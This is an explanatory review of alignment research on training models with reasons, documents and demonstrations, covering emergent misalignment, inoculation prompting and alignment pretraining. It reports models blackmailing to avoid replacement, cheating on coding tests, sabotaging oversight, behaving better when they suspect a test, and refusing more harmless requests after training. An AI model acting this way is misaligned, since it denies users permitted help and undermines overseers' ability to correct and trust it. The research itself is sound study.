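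Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, the person in charge of a power grid's cybersecurity asks what share of the network automated defences should be allowed to affect without human approval. The current limit is 10%, and attackers are exploiting the delay in getting approval. The assistant declines to choose a new number. It asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests letting software take easily reversible steps at once while people approve anything that could seriously disrupt supply.

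Training on three million tokens of such advice reduced harmful behaviour to about 1%, while training on test-like scenarios had taken 85 million tokens to achieve the same result. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct.

None of this advice shows an AI agent refusing to blackmail anyone to save itself, so the model could not simply have copied the tested behaviour. Something more general must have carried over from advising people to making its own choices. Kutasov and colleagues think the model learned ethical reasoning. It might instead have learned to play a more conscientious character, as the persona account would predict, without learning any particular reason for acting that way.

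Rewriting the responses made a large difference. Claude was told to follow the constitution when drafting each answer, and it then compared the draft with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote it. Without this rewriting, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19%, barely below the original 22%. Leaving out an earlier step, which improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

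The drafts already answered ethical questions, so the subject matter alone had little effect. The rewriting may have supplied better reasons, but it could also have changed the advice, the tone and the level of detail. The experiment is good evidence that a response's closeness to the constitution matters, but it doesn't show how much of that closeness comes from the reasons.

The "reasons" in all these datasets were only the explanations the model gave to users, because the researchers had turned off its extended thinking. The model learned these explanations by imitation, like any other demonstration.

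### Documents and stories about the constitution

In separate experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained a pretrained model on synthetic documents, then fine-tuned it on a small set of ordinary chats. The model resorted to blackmail 65% of the time without the documents, and 19% of the time with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. These figures are not comparable with the 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, because that model had been through Anthropic's full training.

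Training on more text lowered the blackmail rate, which was still falling at 350 million tokens. Blog posts, mock academic papers and open-ended essays about the constitution worked better than texts that simply described an AI obeying it. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns more from discussion of the details than from a list of rules.

Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced harmful behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The characters in these stories set boundaries, cope with self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations, while the narrator describes what they are thinking. Many of the stories are about ordinary conversations with users. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this psychological content is necessary, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would work as well.

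The model trained without the documents had no other text in their place, so some of the improvement might come from training on a large amount of careful, varied writing on any subject. Lowet and Kurzeja (*Constitutional adapters*, 2026) tested this possibility on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They had Claude Opus 5 write two collections of advice and stories by almost identical methods, each about 45 million tokens long. One drew on Claude's constitution and the other on a handbook about careful work that did not discuss values. They used each collection to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model.

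Adapters trained on the constitution made the models better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training), while adapters trained on the handbook made them worse at it. Good writing alone therefore doesn't explain the benefit, at least for jailbreaks and small models. But the constitution collection contained both good behaviour and reasons for it, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Subtracting the handbook adapter from the constitution adapter gave the strongest protection, but it also increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points.

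### Whether the effect lasts

Later training can undo what a model learns from documents, so Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the benefits last through reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only ordinary fine-tuning. The other three were trained first on constitution documents, and then given the same ordinary fine-tuning, high-quality examples of harmless behaviour, or conversations about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The benefit of the documents and high-quality examples survived, and having both made the final models better.

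Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found a less durable effect. They used synthetic documents to teach a model compassion for animals, but the advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated instructions. As with OpenAI's negative result, the cause may be that nothing in the later training reinforced what the documents taught.

Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested a related use of documents on Llama 3.3 70B. About 56,000 synthetic documents described exploiting flawed rewards as compatible with being an aligned model. They were meant to keep a model that learned to cheat from misbehaving more widely, but the wider misbehaviour still occurred.

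Some of Anthropic's improvement came from making the training data more varied, without adding any explanation. The researchers added tool descriptions and more elaborate background instructions to the chats used for harmlessness training, but left the users' requests unchanged. Although the tools were never useful for the task, the model improved somewhat faster on the agentic tests, perhaps because good behaviour was no longer tied to the format of an ordinary chat.

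### Documents and demonstrations together

Li and colleagues tested whether documents about a spec add anything to fine-tuning that already includes reasoning. They wrote a spec on how an AI should regard its own replacement. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about shutdown.

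They trained two open models on documents about this spec, then on short conversations that followed it. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models without the documents, on conversations that included written reasoning. The comparison method follows the first stage of deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. The table gives average rates of harmful behaviour on the agentic misalignment tests.

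| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Training on documents and then fine-tuning without written reasoning also beat fine-tuning with written reasoning. This could help oversight because the documents reduce the need to train a model's private reasoning directly, which some researchers worry will make that reasoning a less reliable record of why the model acts.

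The advantage depends on the number of demonstration conversations. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen2.5, models trained on the documents needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach a given level of performance. On Qwen3, they needed about 60 times fewer without written reasoning and 10 times fewer with it.

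With the largest datasets, however, fine-tuning Qwen3 on conversations with reasoning worked as well without the documents as with them. Both methods brought harmful behaviour close to zero, so the tests could no longer distinguish them. For this model, the documents mainly reduced the number of demonstrations needed. They may have other benefits that harder tests would reveal. The scaling experiment used only one training run per condition.

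The tests differed greatly from the training conversations in form, but less in subject. Li and colleagues wrote their spec about the motives that the tests provoke. Anthropic's advice data had a similar focus, because the prompt used to generate its themes described a worry about models taking extreme action to advance their own interests. Both results are evidence that principles can transfer from conversation to action, but they are weaker evidence about dangers the developers did not have in mind.

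### Bare rules, explained rules and subrules

Li and colleagues also compared three specs with the same five core rules. The first stated each rule and the behaviour it required. The second explained the values behind the rules. The third divided the rules into many subrules and was as long as the second. They used the same amount of training text for each spec, so the amount of text alone could not account for a difference in results between explanations and subrules.

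Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules. They differed more in their effect on policy misuse, in which a model twists its own safety rules to justify harm.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Added subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Added explanations | 2% | 0% |

This is a better test of explanation than the comparison between 15% and 3% in Anthropic's experiment, because the alternative was equally long and detailed. It supports the view that a model is less likely to misread a rule if it has learned the rule's purpose. However, the gap on Qwen3 is small, and better subrules might have narrowed the gap on Qwen2.5. Subrules also reduced harmful behaviour overall, so the result gives developers little reason to choose explanations over detailed rules when they can include both.

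### Rewarding traits without explaining them

Jagadeesh and colleagues improved a model's conduct by rewarding beneficial traits, without using synthetic documents beforehand. They replaced 5% of the data in an ordinary reinforcement-learning run with conversations covering fifteen traits and twelve subject areas. Each conversation came with written criteria for the grader. In one conversation, a user preparing a blog post about turmeric and Crohn's disease asks whether a study the assistant cited earlier is real. The assistant earns reward for clearly retracting the claim and for not inventing another citation.

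Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

The gains also extended to subjects outside the added conversations. When those conversations were all about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Another version, trained without health or science conversations, still improved on health tests.

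One control gives this study an advantage over Anthropic's. The researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on seven. The difference must come from what the grader rewarded, not from the variety or difficulty of the conversations.

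The study did not compare training on reasons with training on actions, so it cannot show whether written explanations would have helped further. The model may also have learned its own reasons while being trained to satisfy the grader. But good conduct can evidently spread to new subjects without training on written explanations.

Some of the improvement might reflect caution or general competence. The new model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests, and the ordinary one 13.2%. In everyday chats the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. Refusals don't explain all of the improvement, because the new model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused. Its scores on difficult science questions and software engineering rose too, by 4.7 and 7.1 points. Training in the traits may have made the model more careful on all tasks, which could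 raise some alignment scores without changing its values.

The evidence that the traits persist has a similar weakness. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model's score on general alignment questions fell by 0.07, while a comparison model's fell by 0.46. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have produced some of the same resistance.

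### Predicting which values change together

If training in one subject or trait improves others, developers would want to predict which ones. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studies 66 values from Claude's constitution. The researchers trained separate copies of four open models on each of 49 values, using either example responses or pairs of better and worse responses. They measured every copy's behaviour on all 66 values, using over 11,000 scenarios that each forced a choice between two values.

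Suppose a model scores *a* on one value before training on another, and *a′* afterwards, where 1 means that it always acts on the value. Liu and colleagues define the effect as

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

If training a model to be honest raises its score for fairness from 0.6 to 0.8, *G* is 0.5, because the training has closed half of the remaining gap. If the score falls to 0.3, *G* is −0.5.

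They first tried to predict these effects from how similar the written descriptions of two values were. The predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the real effects, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means an identical ranking. They then compared the model's internal activity when it processed responses that supported or opposed each value. The best of these methods reached a correlation of 0.45, and the maximum possible for any such similarity measure was about 0.89.

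Developers therefore can't tell from the wording of a constitution which values will strengthen one another. They also can't assume that good values will have only good side effects. Liu and colleagues cite research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

The 0.05 result is not evidence that explanations fail to teach values, because the models in the experiment learned from responses instead of explanatory documents. The descriptions were phrases of about 10 to 25 words that gave no reasons, and a separate language model judged how similar they were. An explanation might change which values a model connects, for instance by making clear that empathy doesn't require agreement. Testing that would require training models on the same responses with and without the explanation, then comparing the effects on other values.

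The internal measure may also help predict how well a model keeps to its trained values. Liu and colleagues trained models on 64 sets of six values, then inserted a contrary reply into the conversation and tested whether the models returned to those values. Models did so more reliably when the six values had more similar internal representations, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions had no significant relationship with how reliably the models returned.

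### Whether models recognise the tests

A model may behave well because it recognises a test. The agentic misalignment scenarios give it reason to suspect one, since an AI reading a company's emails is unlikely to find evidence of an executive's affair on the same day that executive plans to shut it down.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *r* be the probability that the model recognises a test, and *u* the rate at which it acts harmfully when it does not. If it always behaves well after recognising a test, the measured rate of harmful behaviour is

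$$m = (1-r)\,u$$

Suppose training leaves *u* at 27.5% but raises *r* from 20% to 90%. The measured rate then falls from 22% to 2.75%. The model would appear to have improved about as much as Claude Sonnet 4 did with ethical reasoning, but it would be no safer in situations it took to be real. These values of *r* are invented, but the explanation is plausible because training on many moral dilemmas could make a model quicker to notice one.

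Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the tests, so the models could not have remembered them. The models could still have behaved better because they suspected they were being tested. The advice data makes this explanation somewhat less likely, because its conversations look quite unlike the tests, though they might still teach a model to notice moral traps. The improvement on the broader assessment also counts against this explanation, but only to the extent that the assessment's scenarios are harder to recognise as artificial.

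In a published transcript, the model trained on advice considers five responses to its planned replacement, including blackmail. It accepts the replacement because the company has followed a legitimate process and the new managers are entitled to change direction. It reflects on what makes an AI trustworthy but does not call the situation fictional or an evaluation. However, a model can suspect a test without writing this down, and a single transcript chosen for publication may not be typical.

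Jagadeesh and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. Sixteen of their 53 tests used privacy-protected material from real use of OpenAI's products. The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 14 of them, so its gains were not confined to artificial prompts. But its average gain on these 16 tests was 3.6 points, compared with an implied average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Real requests may leave less room for improvement, or the model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test. Jagadeesh and colleagues say their results do not rule out the second possibility.

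### Tests by other developers

Most of this evidence comes from the companies whose methods it supports. Anthropic wrote the constitution, used Claude to produce the training data and designed the tests of blackmail. Li and colleagues worked partly through Anthropic's fellowship programme, and many of OpenAI's 53 tests were internal. Their involvement matters less when the outcome is easy to check, such as whether an agent sent a threatening email, than when another model must judge whether a conversation shows misaligned behaviour.

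Another problem is that the same tests were used repeatedly. Kutasov and colleagues report trying many versions of their datasets, and the 3% result came from the best of several added instructions. A version chosen for its high score tends to look slightly better than it is. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop from 15%, but a fresh set of tests would give a fairer estimate of its size.

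The closest thing to an independent replication comes from Google DeepMind, whose interpretability researchers adapted both of Anthropic's training methods for Gemini 3 Flash in June 2026. They wrote a document describing desirable traits, trained the model on texts about an AI with those traits, and fine-tuned it on conversations that demonstrated the traits. The conversations were single exchanges, mostly about difficult advice.

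The experiments used four tests that differed from this training: agentic misalignment, an agent under pressure to break rules to improve performance, a therapist talking to a client with delusions, and an auditor that spent five turns trying to make the model violate a trait. Fine-tuning on conversations improved results on all four, though only mildly on some. The documents helped on most, often adding to the improvement from fine-tuning.

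The researchers also found the documents hard to use. They spent many weeks without good results, and the model often lost much of its general ability. Early versions of the model could list the desired traits when asked but did not reliably act on them. The researchers did find, as Anthropic had, that rewriting was important, and they recommend that developers with limited budgets save the best models for criticising and rewriting the training examples.

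They also found that good demonstrations can teach unwanted behaviour. To encourage the model to seek clarification, they collected conversations in which it sensibly asked the user for more details. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but the dataset contained too few cases where the model should simply answer. The researchers now scan their datasets for such patterns before training.

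Google DeepMind's work adds evidence from another company's model, but it did not compare training on good actions alone with training on good actions plus reasons. The main evidence on that comparison is still Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.

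## What unaligned demonstrations teach

Most of the training data in those experiments showed good behaviour. Some models trained on narrow bad behaviour also began to behave badly in unrelated situations, while others behaved better after reading about misconduct. If models simply copied what they saw, bad examples would have taught them only the misconduct shown.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with a program that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the assistant didn't mention the flaw. When the researchers then asked questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied or gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment* because the training data contained no such answers.

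Nature Asia's *人工知能*, a Japanese summary of the group's January 2026 *Nature* article, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also reports that about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment's two controls. One paired the same requests with secure programs. The other kept the insecure programs but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on security. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the second was harmless because the request explains why the assistant wrote insecure code, without any need to assume bad intentions.

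The odds formula for competing motives shows how this could work. Suppose, using invented figures, that a malicious assistant would hide a flaw in half of its programs and a helpful one would leave a flaw in 1%. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. If the user has asked for a flawed program, both kinds of assistant would supply one, so the factor is close to 1 and the example provides almost no evidence of the assistant's character.

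Other teams have reproduced the effect with bad advice. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports misalignment rates of 40% after training on datasets such as bad medical advice, compared with 6% for insecure code. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27% of prompts on other subjects, and those trained on bad financial advice did so for 35%.

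### The persona explanation

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They first trained copies of the model on incorrect advice in eight fields, including law, health and car maintenance. Training on incorrect advice in any of these fields caused broad misalignment, while training on correct advice in the same fields did not. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

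They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, each with its own direction. Of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the harmful fine-tuning, and tested each by adding it to the original model's activity. The ten most influential features could make the original model give misaligned answers, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better. The strongest of these corresponded to what the researchers call a toxic persona.

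A later OpenAI study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found a feature that had become less active in misaligned models and seemed to represent the ordinary assistant. Restoring its activity brought the misalignment score below 1%. Both findings fit the view that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays.

Two of Wang and colleagues' results help rule out other explanations. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became just as misaligned, which suggests that the fine-tuning did not simply undo safety training. Broad misalignment also appeared when the researchers replaced the written bad answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and a grader rewarded incorrect ones. The written answers came from a model told to give bad ones and might have carried subtle traces of that model's bad behaviour,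 but a reward is a single number and carries far less information. In its private reasoning, one of the models trained this way described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

The persona account leaves some questions open. According to Nature Asia's English summary of the *Nature* article, it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads between tasks. The effect also depends on the data. Wang and colleagues found that training on cheating in real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but didn't make the model broadly misaligned. Ordinary incorrect text written by people had a broad effect only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become somewhat incoherent.

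### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Developers rarely train a model on bad examples alone, and good examples seem very effective at undoing the harm. Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 good examples to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

Dubiński and colleagues found that this remedy can leave some misalignment behind. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the researchers told it to write its answers inside a Python string, to make the prompt look more like the training data, the rate rose to 25%. With the same instruction, the rate was still 22% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

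In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model answered ordinary questions normally, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. So the model's misbehaviour extended beyond poisoning fish recipes, but it was tied to anything connected with the sea.

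Training on good examples afterwards worked better than mixing them in. After further training on 10,000 helpful conversations, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python instruction, still about ten times the rate without the instruction.

Stating an innocent purpose removed nearly all of the effect in the original model, GPT-4o, but not in its successor, GPT-4.1. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the innocent-purpose control with GPT-4.1 and put the test questions in a similar classroom setting, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. The same setting had almost no effect on models trained on secure code.

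### Documents about misaligned AI

Training text also describes bad behaviour. Web text includes many discussions of films about murderous computers and many research papers about deceptive AI, and some researchers worry that models learn from it how an AI is expected to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI.

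The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained others on ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AI chose the aligned action in one set of documents and the misaligned action in the other. In some versions, the researchers spread the documents through the whole of training, where they made up about 1% of the data. In others, they added the documents only during midtraining or in a short final stage.

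The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two options, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers had generated the documents from 2,671 of these scenarios, and the table gives results for those scenarios. After pretraining, all models received the same fine-tuning on conversations and preferences, then answered the test with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

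| Text about AI | Misaligned choices before fine-tuning | Misaligned choices after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Most of it removed | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| Aligned documents in the final stage only | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
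| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned documents in the final stage only | 73.5% | 42.6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The aligned documents also reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, measured before fine-tuning, on the 1,503 scenarios that the researchers had kept out of document generation. However, many of these documents describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and explains why it rejects that action. The model that improved most was therefore trained on many descriptions of misconduct, but in a context that made clear what was wrong with it. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had learned too little about such situations to handle them well.

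The effect of the misaligned documents varied with when they appeared in training. Adding them late made the model worse, and the damage survived fine-tuning. But a model trained with them throughout chose the misaligned option less often after fine-tuning than one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Timing may not be the only cause, however, because the version with documents throughout had about ten times as many as the late versions. The researchers also ran each condition only once because of the cost of pretraining.

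A small model could take the tests easily, but they measure what it predicts an AI would choose, not what an agent does. The comparison model may also have been a weak baseline, since OLMo 2 7B, an open model trained without these documents, chose the misaligned option only 7.7% of the time under the same instruction. Training on the aligned documents did not protect the models from emergent misalignment, and it lowered their average scores on general ability by two to four percentage points.

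### OpenAI's test on a larger model

OpenAI found little benefit from training a model on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents. In the same experiment, it trained a second copy of the model on the same number of misaligned documents and gave a third copy neither kind.

As expected, the model trained on aligned documents did best on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst. All three models scored much higher than in the original study, and the differences between them were smaller.

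In the chat tests, which included deception and blackmail, the models did not rank in the expected order. Both models trained on documents did at least as well as the third model on every test. The model trained on aligned documents did better than the one trained on misaligned documents on blackmail, but worse on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. When OpenAI tested the models as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

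OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents about AI misconduct make the subject more salient to the model, whether the AI in them chooses well or badly. The model might then learn good conduct more quickly during reinforcement learning, which would explain why both sets helped in chat. But that training rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and it is not obvious how this would teach good conduct. The researchers also suggest that the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests. A fourth model trained on neutral text about AI safety could help separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the AI's choices.

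In reply, the team behind the original documents agreed that most of the effect seemed to come from salience, not from giving the model a particular character, and that moving from descriptions to agents' actions is hard. But they pointed out that they had built the dataset in about three days for a narrower purpose, and that the aligned documents had helped in some of the agent tests closest to what those documents covered. They expect better documents to help more.

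These results contrast with emergent misalignment, in which training on six thousand insecure programs can make a model malicious. Training on 230,000 documents about malicious AIs left OpenAI's model no worse in conversation than a model trained without them. One difference is that the insecure programs appear as the assistant's own replies, while the documents describe other AIs. On the character account, a reply is much stronger evidence about the Assistant than a news story about another system. The experiments also differ in later training and model size, so this explanation needs a direct test.

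### Labelling text by quality

If context changes what a bad example teaches, developers can try to supply that context. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Tomasz Korbak and colleagues used a program to score pretraining text for qualities such as toxicity. They put one marker before passages that scored well and another before passages that scored badly. The model learned to predict both kinds of text, and the researchers then prompted it with the marker for good text when they used it.

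In behaviour-cloning terms, the marker becomes part of the state. The model learns one policy for text marked good and another for text marked bad, and developers then prompt it with only the good marker. Korbak and colleagues found that this greatly reduced toxic output while preserving the model's general ability. Filtering out the bad text would also have removed anything else the model could learn from it, such as facts and grammar.

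The models were small by current standards, and the method depends on accurate labels. The manager who preferred months that the bookkeeper closed quickly would have labelled the carelessly kept months as good.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

*Inoculation prompting* attaches the context in ordinary language. Suppose the only available recordings show a bookkeeper who is good with spreadsheets but rounds awkward figures to make the totals match. The engineers add the instruction "Round figures to make the totals match" to every training example. They train the assistant on the recordings, then remove the instruction before deployment. They hope the assistant learns the spreadsheet skills and treats the rounding as something it did because it was told to.

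Two teams published the idea in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programs that cheated by targeting particular tests. Adding a request for this cheating during training made the model cheat less when the request was absent, and it still learned to program. The method also worked on solutions to mathematics problems in which the user's guess was always right. Without it, a model trained on these solutions can learn to agree with users instead of checking their answers.

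Both teams favour the explanation that the instruction already makes the bad behaviour likely, so training on it teaches the model little. This follows from the training objective, because if the instruction raises the probability of a cheating program from 2% to 90%, the loss on that example falls from about 3.9 to 0.1. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally protected better, although the relationship was noisy.

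*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to emergent misalignment by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples. The resulting model still wrote insecure code, but it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions far less often. A more specific prompt, which told the model that its code often contained subtle errors, also worked. A similarly worded placebo that mentioned writing code but not the errors did not work.

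The placebo matters because the absence of the training prompt might be enough to make a model behave well in the test. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, warn that researchers can misread results when the method makes the training prompts differ from the test prompts. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the placebo created a similar difference but didn't protect the model, so the difference alone doesn't explain the benefit.

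Inoculation also has drawbacks. Wichers and colleagues report that it sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Inoculation also requires developers to know in advance which bad behaviour the data contain. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models could still misbehave when given a harmless prompt. GPT-4.1 models trained with the "malicious, evil" prompt gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original model did not.

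In one experiment, the researchers trained models on thousands of ordinary answers mixed with 90 harmless ones that matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The models called themselves Hitler in 31% of replies when a question used the same format as the 90 answers. Adding the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training mostly prevented this when the models were tested without it. When the researchers put the prompt back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. The rate was also substantial with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", though it varied widely between training runs.

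The leak may be smaller in practice, because Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately false answers, the inoculation prompt drew out misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the false answers. Prompts with similar wording no longer had any effect. But training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B in a similar test.

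Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues argue in *Don’t Inoculate Everything* that using one inoculation prompt for every example leaves it unclear when each trait should appear, and can weaken the good trait under ordinary prompts. Gautam and Shah (2026) report in *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting* that consistency training, which teaches a model to respond alike across different prompts, reduces the misalignment that remains after inoculation prompting, using few resources.

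### Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

A bad demonstration can also be useful because it is worse than another one. Daniel Brown and colleagues used this in 2019 in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Their method takes several imperfect demonstrations and a ranking from worst to best. It then looks for a reward function *r* under which the better ones score higher. If $R_i$ is the total reward of demonstration *i*, the model of the ranking is

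$$P(j \text{ ranks above } i) = \frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_{s \in i} r(s)$$

where the sum runs over the states in the demonstration. This is the same assumption that developers make when they train a reward model on human comparisons.

Suppose the engineers have recordings of three months' accounts, ranked from worst to best, with eight, five and two unexplained entries. A clone trained on all three months would leave about five unexplained entries a month, and one trained only on the best month would leave two. If the reward is −0.5 for each unexplained entry, neighbouring months differ by 1.5 points, so the formula gives an 82% probability of ranking each neighbouring pair correctly. An assistant that maximises this reward will try to leave no unexplained entries, although nobody demonstrated that.

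Brown and colleagues tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots. The learner often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. There is no reason to expect this from ordinary cloning, which lacks the information that the ranking gave the learner about the direction of improvement.

That direction can be wrong. If the bookkeeper also closed the better months faster, a reward for speed would fit the ranking just as well, and the assistant might learn to close the accounts without reading them. Extrapolation also works better for a game score than for a trait such as friendliness, which is good only in moderation.

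### What plain copying does not explain

A supporter of imitation can fairly object that the insecure-code experiment and its control use different demonstrations. The user's request is part of the state, so one dataset shows the assistant writing flawed code unasked and the other shows it writing flawed code at the user's request. A perfect clone would reproduce each behaviour in the situations that its dataset covers.

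But the two models differ strikingly on questions that neither dataset covers, such as how to make a quick buck. The cloning objective does not determine the answers to those questions.

Two further experiments by Tan and colleagues suggest that a model's existing associations strongly affect how it generalises. In one, they fine-tuned a model to express unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The answers contained nothing harmful for the model to copy, yet it became misaligned on unrelated questions, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. Adding the "malicious, evil" prompt during training reduced the effect here too, which suggests that the model associated the odd tastes with a bad character.

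In the other experiment, they taught a model that an assistant named Alice writes in capitals and one named Bob writes in Spanish. A prompt that relied on one of these associations could then inoculate the model against the matching habit. The same prompt, attached to the same demonstrations, had not worked before the model learned the association, so its effect depended on what the model had already learned.

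This supports the people who want to teach reasons, since an explanation can change what an example is evidence of. An engineer who keeps the recording of a falsified entry could add that an instructor had asked the bookkeeper for a sample to use in a fraud-detection class. But the models interpret examples more crudely than a person would. No sensible person would connect a request for a Python string with malice, or adopt an unexpected character because somebody had forbidden it. The engineer would still need to test the assistant on prompts that mention instructors, classes and samples, because ordinary questions might not reveal what else it had learned.
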